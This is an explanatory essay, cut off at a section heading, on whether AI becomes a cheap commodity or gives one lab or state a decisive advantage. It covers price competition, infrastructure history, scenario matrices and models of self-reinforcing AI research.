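# Commoditised AI versus transformative AI: how the economic payoff of AI depends on whether capability gains are large

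## What the two scenarios mean and how they differ

Commoditised AI and transformative AI are two scenarios for how artificial intelligence might pay off economically. In the first, capable models become cheap and interchangeable, and nearly everyone who uses them sees modest gains. In the second, a developer builds a system so much more capable than the rest that it changes the economy's growth rate or the balance of power between states. Published forecasts span both scenarios. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

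### Models, tokens and the measurement of capability

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the program performs well. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model. Training can be very expensive even when each use is very cheap.

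A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The term is loose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes such models only as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Most frontier developers keep their models' weights private and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone may download and run the models, subject to a licence. Developers behind the frontier can catch up by downloading these models or by other means, such as distillation, in which a weaker model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one.

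Sellers usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 words of English. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, so a 750-word memo costs about four cents to write, plus the charge for any text the model reads first.

Comparing models across several years is awkward, because any one test (a benchmark, in the field's vocabulary) is informative for only a short time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on a set of school-level word problems and 1% on a mock mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the same competition in August 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by merging 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from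 *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It places models and benchmarks on the same line, and uses the models that have taken several tests to work out how hard each test is relative to the others. The formula that Epoch AI fits to the data is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability exactly equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half.

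On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 and GPT-5 150. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top place in October 2026 at 169. Newer models overtook both within weeks. A buyer can use a ten-point gap to predict which model should do better on hard tests, but can infer very little about how much money the difference would earn. In November, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own office for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six, including the two that led the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

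### Creating value and capturing it

Economists usually look for a technology's effect in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If the same workers with the same buildings and machines produce 1% more than last year, TFP has risen by 1%. A technology has a level effect if it makes an economy permanently richer but growth returns to its old rate, and a growth effect if it changes the rate itself. Growth compounds, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while one growing at 18% doubles in a little over four.

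Rich economies ordinarily grow by roughly 2% a year. In the highest-growth scenario by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, the rate reaches 18%. Daron Acemoglu of MIT projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over a decade. AI Frontiers describes the difference between Korinek's and Acemoglu's figures as 25-fold, but that compares an annual rate with a ten-year total. The gap between the annual rates is closer to 250-fold.

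None of these figures show who gets the money. Suppose a model saves a law firm $500 of staff time on a contract, and the firm pays $5 for the tokens. The value created is $500 minus the cost of the computing. The developer gets at most $5 and must cover the computing out of that. The law firm keeps the rest, at least until competition with other firms forces it to pass the saving on to clients through lower fees. So AI could be worth trillions to its users while the companies that sell it struggle. A company can also grow rich on a product that adds very little to national output.

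### Two questions inside one

Whether AI is commoditised or transformative depends both on how much more a much better system can do than a good one and on how quickly rivals obtain the same capability.

Policy arguments can easily conflate how much AI improves with how hard it is to copy. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, objects to treating AI as a decisive race, partly because the technology has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, and partly because China's lag at the frontier has shrunk to two or three months. Each claim could be true without the other. Competitors might closely imitate an enormously powerful system within months, or take years to match a modest improvement. Masoud (2026), in *Diffuse and Democratize*, a Georgetown student fellow's essay on US strategy, separates the pace of progress from the ease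 of copying, but works out the consequences of only two combinations, fast progress with easy copying and slow progress with lasting bottlenecks. The essay doesn't work out the consequences of fast progress that nobody else can copy, which is the case that most alarms governments.

Crossing the two questions gives four outcomes.

| | Rivals obtain it quickly | Rivals obtain it slowly |
|---|---|---|
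| A much better system does only a little more | Cheap, ordinary commodity. Example: Meta's Muse Ember, a low-cost model for repetitive work | Ordinary market power. Example: the premium on Claude Fable 5.2, for as long as rivals fail to match it |
| A much better system does far more | Widely shared abundance. Example: steam power | Decisive advantage. Hypothetical example: a far stronger successor to GPT-6 Cyber in the hands of one state |

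Muse Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens, an eightieth of the price of Fable 5.2. Meta built it to handle routine steps while a larger model does the planning. Thinking Machines Lab and Baidu released lower-cost models at about the same time, and Baidu published its model's weights, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A customer who needs invoices sorted has many near-substitutes, and so keeps most of the value of the sorting.

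Fable 5.2 is worth its higher price for a narrower range of work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds it not meaningfully better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but well worth having for long or difficult tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already do not justify its price. The same model can therefore belong in different boxes for different tasks. The copying here is also arguably not that slow, since GPT-6.2 Astra is already alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI.

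Steam power is an imperfect example of shared abundance because it took decades to spread, but it fits in the most important respect, since the leader could not keep it to itself. Masoud recounts that Britain tried to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating, but they left anyway and took the industry with them. "Quickly" in the table has to mean quickly compared with the time a leader needs to turn a capability into something that rivals cannot undo. Three months may be a long time in a cyber conflict but a very short time in shipbuilding.

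No existing system clearly belongs in the last box, but GPT-6 Cyber gives an idea of what might. In testing it found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI sells it only to security customers it has approved. Such flaws are as useful to attackers as to defenders. But followers are not far behind in this field. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on a cybersecurity version of the ECI as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A decisive advantage would need both a much larger capability gain and a much longer lag, enough that rivals could no longer stop the leader from getting its way.

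The size of a capability gain can also affect how quickly others copy it. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal points out that if advanced models can improve AI development itself, the gap between the leading powers and their followers could widen until the followers never catch up. In that case, a large gain would slow copying. But a large gain also gives everyone else a reason to spend whatever it takes to copy it.

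### The Sullivan and Feldman matrix

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman ask the same two questions and add a third about the rival. Sullivan was the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman is a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the US government.

They ask first whether progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or stays "bounded and jagged". Bounded progress runs into limits, at least for a while. Jagged progress is uneven, so a system may be superb at mathematics or coding but poor at judgement or physical work. They then ask whether catching up is easy or hard. It is easy if rivals can rely on espionage, stolen weights, distillation or clever training on older chips, and hard if a frontier capability depends on everything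 underneath the model, including hardware, data, talent and institutional know-how. Last, they ask whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption and expecting to imitate later. People disagree about this last question. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to evidence that the American story of a race misrepresents China's priorities.

Three questions with two answers each give eight possible worlds, and the value of a narrow American lead varies a good deal among them.

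| World | Progress | Catching up | China | What a narrow lead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Possibly lasting economic and military dominance, and a short window in which to decide whether to stop others |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Sole possession of the frontier, with time to put safety first |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | A short-lived edge, though falling behind even briefly is dangerous |
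| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A fleeting window for blocking rivals or strengthening defences |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A real edge in a long contest, where early and wide use counts for more |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead and time to apply it in medicine, education and industry |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Little in itself, since the advantage goes to whoever commercialises and spreads systems faster |
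| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Very little, as in the contest over 5G mobile networks, which turned on deployment and scale |

Sullivan and Feldman say that with superintelligence even a narrow lead could prove decisive, but the worlds they describe support a weaker claim. Where copying is easy, the lead soon disappears, and they recommend racing "defensively", which means staying at the frontier while strengthening computer networks, infrastructure and protections against biological attack. They argue that being first might still matter in World Three because, if progress compounds, the early mover starts improving sooner. A compounding lead is a strong assumption, and they treat the extreme version, in which nobody can ever catch up, as a limiting case rather than a baseline.

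China's intentions mostly affect how long a lead lasts, and they could change quickly. Sullivan and Feldman expect Beijing to start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so World Two looks temporary. Washington can also influence the answer to the second question, for example by tightening or loosening chip export controls.

AI can still bring large gains in the matrix's "bounded" worlds, so "bounded" should not be equated with "small gain" in the simpler table. These worlds still contain impressive scientific, economic and military applications, and AI could raise growth a great deal without improving itself. The matrix is a planning exercise, written from Washington's point of view. Sullivan and Feldman put no probabilities on the eight worlds and offer little evidence about which one is nearest. They advise officials to pick a base case and then test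 each policy against the others.

The matrix is most useful for the economics because it separates what a lead is worth to a state from what it is worth to a company. In World Three, superintelligence exists, but many of the firms that built it fail because competitors copy each advance before it earns a return. The surviving firms last because they have better business models, and better AI models may not save the rest. The problem is milder in World Seven, where investors put in too little because they see no profit they can defend. In both worlds, the government still needs someone to stay at the frontier for its own security, but private investors may no longer pay for it.

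## The case that AI models become a commodity

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow there, make the fullest version of the commodity case in *Up the Stack* (2026). They expect competition to push the price of inference towards the cost of producing one more token, which would leave little profit for a company that only sells access to a model. They also expect AI to change the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did, so they don't think a commodity market for models has to mean modest gains.

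*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) traces the popular form of the argument to an April 2023 Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". "Moat" is investors' term for whatever protects a company's profits from competitors.

### The Bertrand paradox

The argument rests on a theory that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1883. Suppose two companies, A and B, sell tokens that buyers cannot tell apart. Each company spends $2 on computing for every additional million tokens, which is its marginal cost. Every buyer chooses the cheaper seller, and if the prices are equal, the two companies split the market equally.

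Both companies start at $10, so each earns $8 per million tokens on half the market. If A cuts its price to $9.90, it earns ten cents less per million tokens but takes all of B's customers, and its profit almost doubles. B now sells nothing, so it does better by charging $9.80. The undercutting continues until the price reaches $2, where a company that charges more loses all its customers and one that charges less loses money on every token.

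Let c be the marginal cost and D(p) the quantity buyers want at price p. When both companies charge p, each earns ½(p − c)D(p). By charging slightly less, either one can earn almost (p − c)D(p), nearly twice as much. Undercutting is therefore profitable whenever p is above c, so the only stable price is p = c.

Economists call this a paradox because a single rival is enough to bring the price down from the monopoly level to cost, and further rivals make no difference. The result is especially bad for AI labs, the companies that develop models. At a price of $2, company A recovers the cost of computing for inference but none of the cost of training, however many tokens it sells.

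Real markets rarely reach this point, because usually products differ, one seller has lower costs, or companies that compete year after year learn not to undercut each other. Narayanan and Kapur accept that firms normally avoid this outcome, but they claim that inference comes unusually close to it.

### How well inference fits the conditions

The paradox applies only when buyers regard the products as the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with models that perform alike, and customers can compare them on hundreds of public benchmarks. In *As AI Gets Cheaper, the Real Business Opportunity Is Shifting* (Jarry, 2026), the entrepreneur Jeremy Jarry cites a Stanford finding that the best models from four American labs were within 25 points of each other in March on Arena, a leaderboard where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. A 25-point gap means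 voters prefer the stronger model about 54% of the time.

But buyers don't treat the models as identical. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. Under Bertrand competition, a discount that large would have won nearly the whole market. A new version of Anthropic's Sonnet model drew users mostly from older Sonnets and very few from other companies' models. The evidence for similarity is weaker than for the other conditions, although it may be getting stronger. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) reports a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models supplied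 over a third of the tokens, up from 23% a year earlier.

A could also profit from having lower costs. If it could produce a million tokens for $1 while B needed $2, it could charge $1.99 and keep the difference. Narayanan and Kapur think this is unlikely to last, because techniques spread fast and the leading labs spend similar amounts on training. But for their costs to be similar, the labs also need similar chips. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2025) estimates that a token costs about five times as much to produce on a three-year-old Nvidia H100 as on the newer GB200. *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), from the investment research firm Morningstar, argues that the leading labs are building a cost advantage through bulk discounts on computing, custom chips and accumulated know-how. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have this advantage, it would protect them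 from newcomers but not from one another.

Sellers must also be free to cut prices. Railways and utilities sometimes colluded, openly or tacitly, to keep prices up. Labs would find that harder because cheaper models are only slightly behind the frontier. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, describe open-weight models as a ceiling on what the labs can charge. Their own example suggests the ceiling is high, since the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Still, *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported that the labs had begun to compete openly on cost by autumn 2026. OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80%, according to *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026) by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz.

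A developer can send a request to a different supplier by editing a setting, and routing software hides most of the remaining differences. Moving a whole business process can be expensive, however. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month, and that most firms with several still sent over 90% of their use to one of them. This may mean that customers are content, but Kshirsagar and Chen think many are locked in, or soon will be, because companies write prompts and tests to suit a particular model and spend months building it into their systems.

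The last condition is the absence of local monopolies. A railway might face no competitor on its route, whereas a lab can serve customers almost anywhere. But a shortage of computing power could also protect sellers from price competition, since a company gains nothing by undercutting its rival if it cannot serve the extra customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarcity to keep the labs' margins high, while Narayanan and Kapur argue that new data centres and better algorithms will end the shortage. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect it to persist but think other companies will profit from it. SemiAnalysis projected that AI chips would take 90% of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. That gives the bargaining power to TSMC, Nvidia and the makers of memory chips, because the labs have to buy from them, either directly or through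 a cloud company.

### Six earlier infrastructure industries

Narayanan and Kapur also compare AI with six industries that needed huge investment before they could sell anything. In four of them, the builders ended up with thin margins or worse, while their customers prospered.

| Industry | What happened to the builders | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | US returns of about 15% a year up to 1860, then many bankruptcies | Capacity caught up with demand |
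| Electricity | Investors lost over $2 billion when Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932 | Regulators later capped what the surviving monopolies could charge |
| Telecoms and fibre | About $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared | Capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years and prices crashed |
| Commercial aviation | Typical net margins of 2–4%, often less than the cost of capital | Airlines sell much the same product |
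| Cloud computing | Lasting profits | Customers find it costly to move their data and software |
| Chip fabrication | Lasting profits for TSMC | TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips |

Cloud companies escaped commoditisation by making themselves more like software firms. They offer services that work only on their own systems, charge customers to take data out, and give discounts to those who commit to spending in advance. TSMC escaped it by becoming very hard to replace.

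In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer who runs Princeton's technology policy clinic, argues instead that railways, utilities and telecom companies failed to capture the value they created largely because of rules and structural limits. American railways had to carry everyone's freight at reasonable rates, so they charged by weight and distance and could not take a share of a good harvest. They didn't know which farms were doing well and had no easy way to go into farming themselves. AI companies face none of these limits. No regulator caps the price of a token, providers can see which applications are growing, and Microsoft and Google already sell software that competes with their own customers' products.

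The later history of railways lends Kshirsagar some support. Buck, in the *Yale Law Journal*, attributes the profits of American railways today to the deregulation of the 1970s and 1980s. But deregulated railways could profit from routes with little competition, and AI labs have no equivalent. Airlines, which Kshirsagar leaves out, are arguably a better comparison. The United States stopped regulating domestic air fares in the late 1970s, but competition still kept margins thin. Regulation explains part of the record, but close competition keeps prices down even without it.

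Kshirsagar also doubts that later businesses would get cheap infrastructure if AI investors lost their money, as they did when railway and fibre investors lost theirs. Railway tracks lasted for decades and much of the fibre from the 1990s is still in use, but Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips wear out or become obsolete in one to three years. Recent prices suggest that this estimate is too pessimistic. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that rental prices were rising in 2026 even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

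### How much revenue the investment needs

Narayanan and Kapur calculate how much the labs would have to sell to make up for thin margins. Companies may invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering $4 trillion over five years would take $0.8 trillion a year in profit, which at a 5% net margin would require $16 trillion a year in sales. Recovering $8 trillion would require $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's current output.

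The result depends heavily on what the 5% measures. Accountants normally subtract a yearly charge for buildings and equipment before calculating net margin, so a company with a 5% net margin would already have recovered that year's share of its investment. The calculation only works if the 5% is what remains after running costs but before paying for the data centres. On that definition, a margin of 25% would reduce the requirement to $3.2–6.4 trillion.

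Kshirsagar and Chen start from an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the industry's annual revenue in 2030 will fall about $800 billion short of what it needs. They raise the shortfall to over $1.5 trillion by assuming that companies must replace their chips every one to three years, rather than the five or six that companies assume in their accounts. If older chips keep their value, as the rental market suggests, the true figure should be closer to Bain's.

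Volume will certainly grow as tokens get cheaper. Narayanan and Kapur say that demand could grow so much that total spending rises despite lower prices, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Early evidence only weakly supports this. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut by one provider of a model raises its sales by slightly more than 10%, and some of those sales presumably come from other providers. Tunguz reports that prices fell by 41% while token use rose by 50%. If both figures cover the same sales, total spending fell by about 11%. But these are short-run responses, and companies may take years to find new uses for cheap tokens.

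### Moving up the stack

Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to stop depending on token sales before the trap closes, so they do not conclude that the labs will fail. The "stack" in their title is the series of layers between a chip and a customer's finished work. Models sit near the bottom, above the data centres. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code come next, then systems that draw on a company's own documents and records.

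At the top, labs sell agents as "digital workers". Anthropic launched an early example, Claude Tag, in June 2026. A digital worker in every team would pick up unwritten knowledge of how the company runs, which the company would lose if it changed supplier. Narayanan and Kapur describe such a worker as an employee that the company effectively cannot fire. Digital workers would also let the labs compete for what companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. The labs are also sending engineers into large companies to redesign work around AI, which brings in money now and ties the customer more closely to one supplier.

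A lab can avoid Bertrand's undercutting by selling a product rather than tokens. A customer's saved conversations, documents and custom workflows are hard to move, even if the underlying model is easy to replace. Staff may lose the skill to work without a particular tool or grow fond of it, as users did with GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back after they protested its removal. In legal or strategic work, buyers often cannot judge the quality of the work even after receiving it, so they stay with a name they trust. Enterprise software companies have kept customers in similar ways for decades, with gross margins of 75% or more.

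Some of these methods are still weak. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT never created much lock-in. A lab could charge by results, for example by taking a fee for each customer complaint it resolves, but then the customer has a reason to combine several complaints into one and the lab has a reason to close complaints it hasn't fixed. Before they sign, large buyers can also insist on the right to take their data elsewhere.

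The labs also face stronger competitors in the market for applications built on AI models. Microsoft and Google can add AI to software that companies already pay for, and firms such as Salesforce and SAP hold much of the data that a digital worker would need. According to Bloomberg Opinion, the cloud companies are better placed than the labs because they earn money whichever model a customer chooses. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the gains to go to chipmakers and to businesses that reorganise themselves around AI. Narayanan and Kapur reply that this view assumes the labs will continue to sell only models.

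Morningstar is more optimistic about the labs and points to a feedback loop in which heavy use improves the models and better models attract more use. The loop works only if the labs learn from what their customers do. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that the most valuable data stays on the customers' servers and that contracts usually forbid the labs to train on it. They say coding may be an exception.

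The market may also divide, with cheap models becoming a commodity while the best products keep their margins. Nathan Lambert, whose forecast Narayanan and Kapur describe, expects people at the frontier of knowledge work to pay large premiums for the leading labs' products while everyone else makes do with open models. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, reaches a similar result with a formal model. In its model, when a cheap open model enters, users with low-value tasks switch to it and users with high-value tasks stay with the premium seller, so the seller does best to cut prices for those in between.

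Narayanan and Kapur worry more about AI labs escaping commoditisation than about them failing to. Investors lose money if the labs fail, but success could let a few companies raise costs for every business that depends on them. Both want regulators to require portability while customers can still leave.

### If the frontier keeps moving

Bertrand's result describes a stable market, but the AI market is still changing. Nicolas accepts that each model soon becomes a commodity but argues that the labs do not, because they keep replacing their old models with better ones. A lab may be able to charge a premium for each new model for a few months without ever needing a permanent advantage over its competitors.

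An AI lab can stay ahead for a long time and still make little profit, because it has to spend what it earns on the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its scanner revenue to stay ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Garicano and Saa-Requejo quote. At that rate, costs rise roughly eighty-fold in five years.

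Narayanan and Kapur call this an upgrade treadmill and expect models to become a commodity when it slows, though they do not say when that will be. The prediction of thin margins is therefore about a later stage of the industry, and one lab's high profits this year would not refute it.

A sudden jump in capability would be a more serious problem for their case. If one lab's models learned to improve themselves and left the others far behind, buyers would no longer have a close substitute and the price war would never start. Narayanan and Kapur consider this highly implausible, and add that many investors and governments cannot bet on it and must plan for a world where it doesn't happen. That is sensible advice, but it isn't evidence that the jump is unlikely. A lab that pulled ahead a little more each year would also eventually escape price competition.

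### Adoption before the race

For a government, the commodity view implies that owning the best model matters less than using good models well. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this case in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). He argues that American security officials have prepared for the wrong contest, a sprint to be first to artificial general intelligence. He expects a "diffusion marathon" in which countries compete over decades to spread AI through their economies.

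Electricity is a precedent: Ding told the *South China Morning Post* (2026) that it began to benefit American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo. Engineers first had to develop other inventions, such as steam turbines. Factory owners also had to replace a central steam engine and its belts with separate electric motors, as Kshirsagar recounts. To get such gains from AI, a country needs what Ding calls diffusion capacity, the ability to spread a technology from leading companies and universities to small businesses in places like Iowa or inland China.

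Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain why a better model often doesn't help. A tax authority can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but officials must justify every decision in law and defend it on appeal. A newer model speeds up the search, which wasn't the bottleneck. Starting in 2009, the United States spent $27 billion digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in.

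When Ding testified to the US Senate in 2023, China looked far weaker by diffusion capacity than by research output. Its government has since made adoption a priority. According to congressional testimony in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A researcher in a Harvard Kennedy School interview says that leading in language models does not automatically mean leading in AI for the physical world, where China may compete on different strengths.

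Wide adoption also spreads the harm when systems fail. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) therefore measures success by the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this measure, a country that recovers quickly from failures could overtake one that adopts faster.

The strategy relies on good models remaining available to countries that don't build them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo worry that a government or a dominant supplier might restrict access, so they want Europe and other middle powers to pay for a shared open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. The model would keep prices down in normal times and provide a fallback in a crisis. They think it is affordable partly because private investors in China spent only $12.4 billion on AI in 2025, against $286 billion in the United States. That comparison probably makes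 the plan look more affordable than it is, since it leaves out Chinese state spending.

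## The case that a much more capable system gives a decisive advantage

A country that relies on a shared model one or two steps behind the frontier is betting that those steps matter little. People who expect a decisive advantage think the last steps could eventually matter more than all the earlier ones. They can accept that today's models are easy to copy and that competition is pushing prices down, and still argue that the owner of a later system that can do AI research itself could turn a lead of months into a permanent one.

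### Where the idea comes from

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a very demanding standard, and the advantage needed to meet it depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

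The usual precedent is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. In *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The United States never tried, so the case is weak evidence for either view.

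The readers also discussed how much more productive a small group would have to become to outcompete the rest of the world. For a team with a budget of $1 billion, the figure was something like 10,000 times. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, added that even then the team would account for only a modest fraction of world output. A project that spends $100 billion a year could reach the same output by becoming 100 times more productive. Christiano thought a fast and unexpected jump could be decisive, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without one.

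### The argument in four premises

The current version of the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. The best AI then produces the fastest improvements in AI, so the leader's margin grows.
3. Nearly every strategic capability, from weapons design to industrial output, comes to depend on access to the best AI.
4. The leader can turn its margin into an unassailable position before rivals catch up or stop it.

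If all four are true, a small early lead is enough to give a decisive advantage, and a government that falls behind can't catch up later by spending more.

A growing margin is the most unusual part of this, since followers normally gain on leaders. Let G be the gap in capability between the two. If nothing else affects it, the gap changes according to

dG/dt = λG

so it grows exponentially when λ is positive and shrinks when λ is negative. Tobias Sytsma, a RAND economist, builds a larger model around this relation in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026). At the top of Sytsma's range λ is 0.5, and the gap doubles about every 17 months. At −0.25, the value for a world where AI progress hits a wall, the gap halves in a little under three years.

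Sytsma's full model adds two more feedback loops. Wider use of AI improves the technology through experience, and higher income pays for more hardware. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values. In about a fifth of the runs, the two sides converged, and in about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Where investment responded quickly, that hundredfold gap appeared in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month head start.

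These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma deliberately chose wide ranges and assumed that AI can replace human labour completely. Comparing them is more informative, and suggests that whether AI research is self-reinforcing matters far more than the length of the leader's head start. A head start eight times as long made the extreme result only about a third more common, whereas 96% of the extreme results involved a positive λ.

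Even people who take the prospect of AI rapidly speeding up its own progress seriously are unsure it will happen. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI could soon compress years of its own progress into months. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. But they also name several things that could slow this down, including diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months.

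The leader may also fail to keep the benefit to itself. A follower who rents the leader's best model can use it to speed up its own research, and Anthropic says that Chinese labs already do this with American models. A lab that wants its margin to grow therefore has a reason to stop or delay selling its best system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts also expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

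### What the market does not show

That possibility is why believers in a decisive advantage don't see falling token prices as strong evidence against their view. Prices, market shares and switching rates cover only the models that labs sell. According to Chan and colleagues, companies first use the systems that matter most for AI research internally, and they could automate much of that research without outsiders noticing.

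They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. Leading labs now employ thousands. A lab in that position could rent out its artificial researchers or use them to develop its next model. If each model helps to build a much better one, the lab might earn more in the long run by using them itself, even when customers offer good money for them. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's book compared such a project to a large island whose internal trade is invisible to the outside economy.

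The argument is sound within limits, but it also makes it easy to excuse missing evidence, since nobody outside a lab can check what it is holding back. A lab also needs revenue to pay for computing, and customers who can't buy its best model may go to a competitor that sells one nearly as good. A lab can probably afford to hold a model back for a few months, but doing so for years would require very patient investors or government funding.

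### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, gives a more concrete version of the argument by describing two possible outcomes of the competition between the United States and China. In one, Washington tightens its controls on chips, makes it harder for Chinese labs to distil American models, and helps democracies adopt AI faster. American models are then 12–24 months ahead in 2028, and their lead is growing. When an American lab releases a major new model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

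In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China adopts its models faster across its economy and armed forces, and wins customers in poorer countries with cheap data centres. The balance of power shifts towards Beijing even though its models are still slightly worse. So even on Anthropic's account, a lead of a few months isn't worth much against a rival that is better at adoption.

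Anthropic makes a weaker claim than Bostrom's definition requires. It expects a continuing contest with no finish line, in which a large lead would let democracies set the rules. The lead would last because more compute, meaning the chips that train and run models, allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms. This cycle speeds up as AI does more of the research.

Anthropic hopes policy can produce the 12–24 month lead, and it puts the current American lead at "at least several months". It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That exaggerates the difference in compute between the two countries, because Chinese labs also use American chips smuggled in or rented abroad, and Nvidia sells to the whole world. Another estimate in the paper gives the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector,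 but only if Washington strengthens its restrictions.

Anthropic doesn't show how it converts a lead in chips into a lead in months, but a rough check is possible. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute, and better software divides the compute needed for any given capability by s each year. A follower who learns the same techniques then needs ln(k)/ln(s) years to reach the leader's current capability. When k is 11, a lag of 24 months implies that s is about 3.3, and a lag of 12 months implies that s is 11. The range is therefore plausible if software improves at a rate between those two. Secret techniques would lengthen the lag, and distillation would shorten it.

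Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, because it sells expensive closed models in competition with Chinese ones that cost far less, and each policy it recommends would hinder those competitors. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, who argues for putting adoption first, also accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. On chips, however, people with different interests support Anthropic's view, since executives at leading Chinese labs also say that a shortage of compute is holding them back. Anthropic offers much less support for its claim that a lead, once established, would keep growing.

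### One race or several

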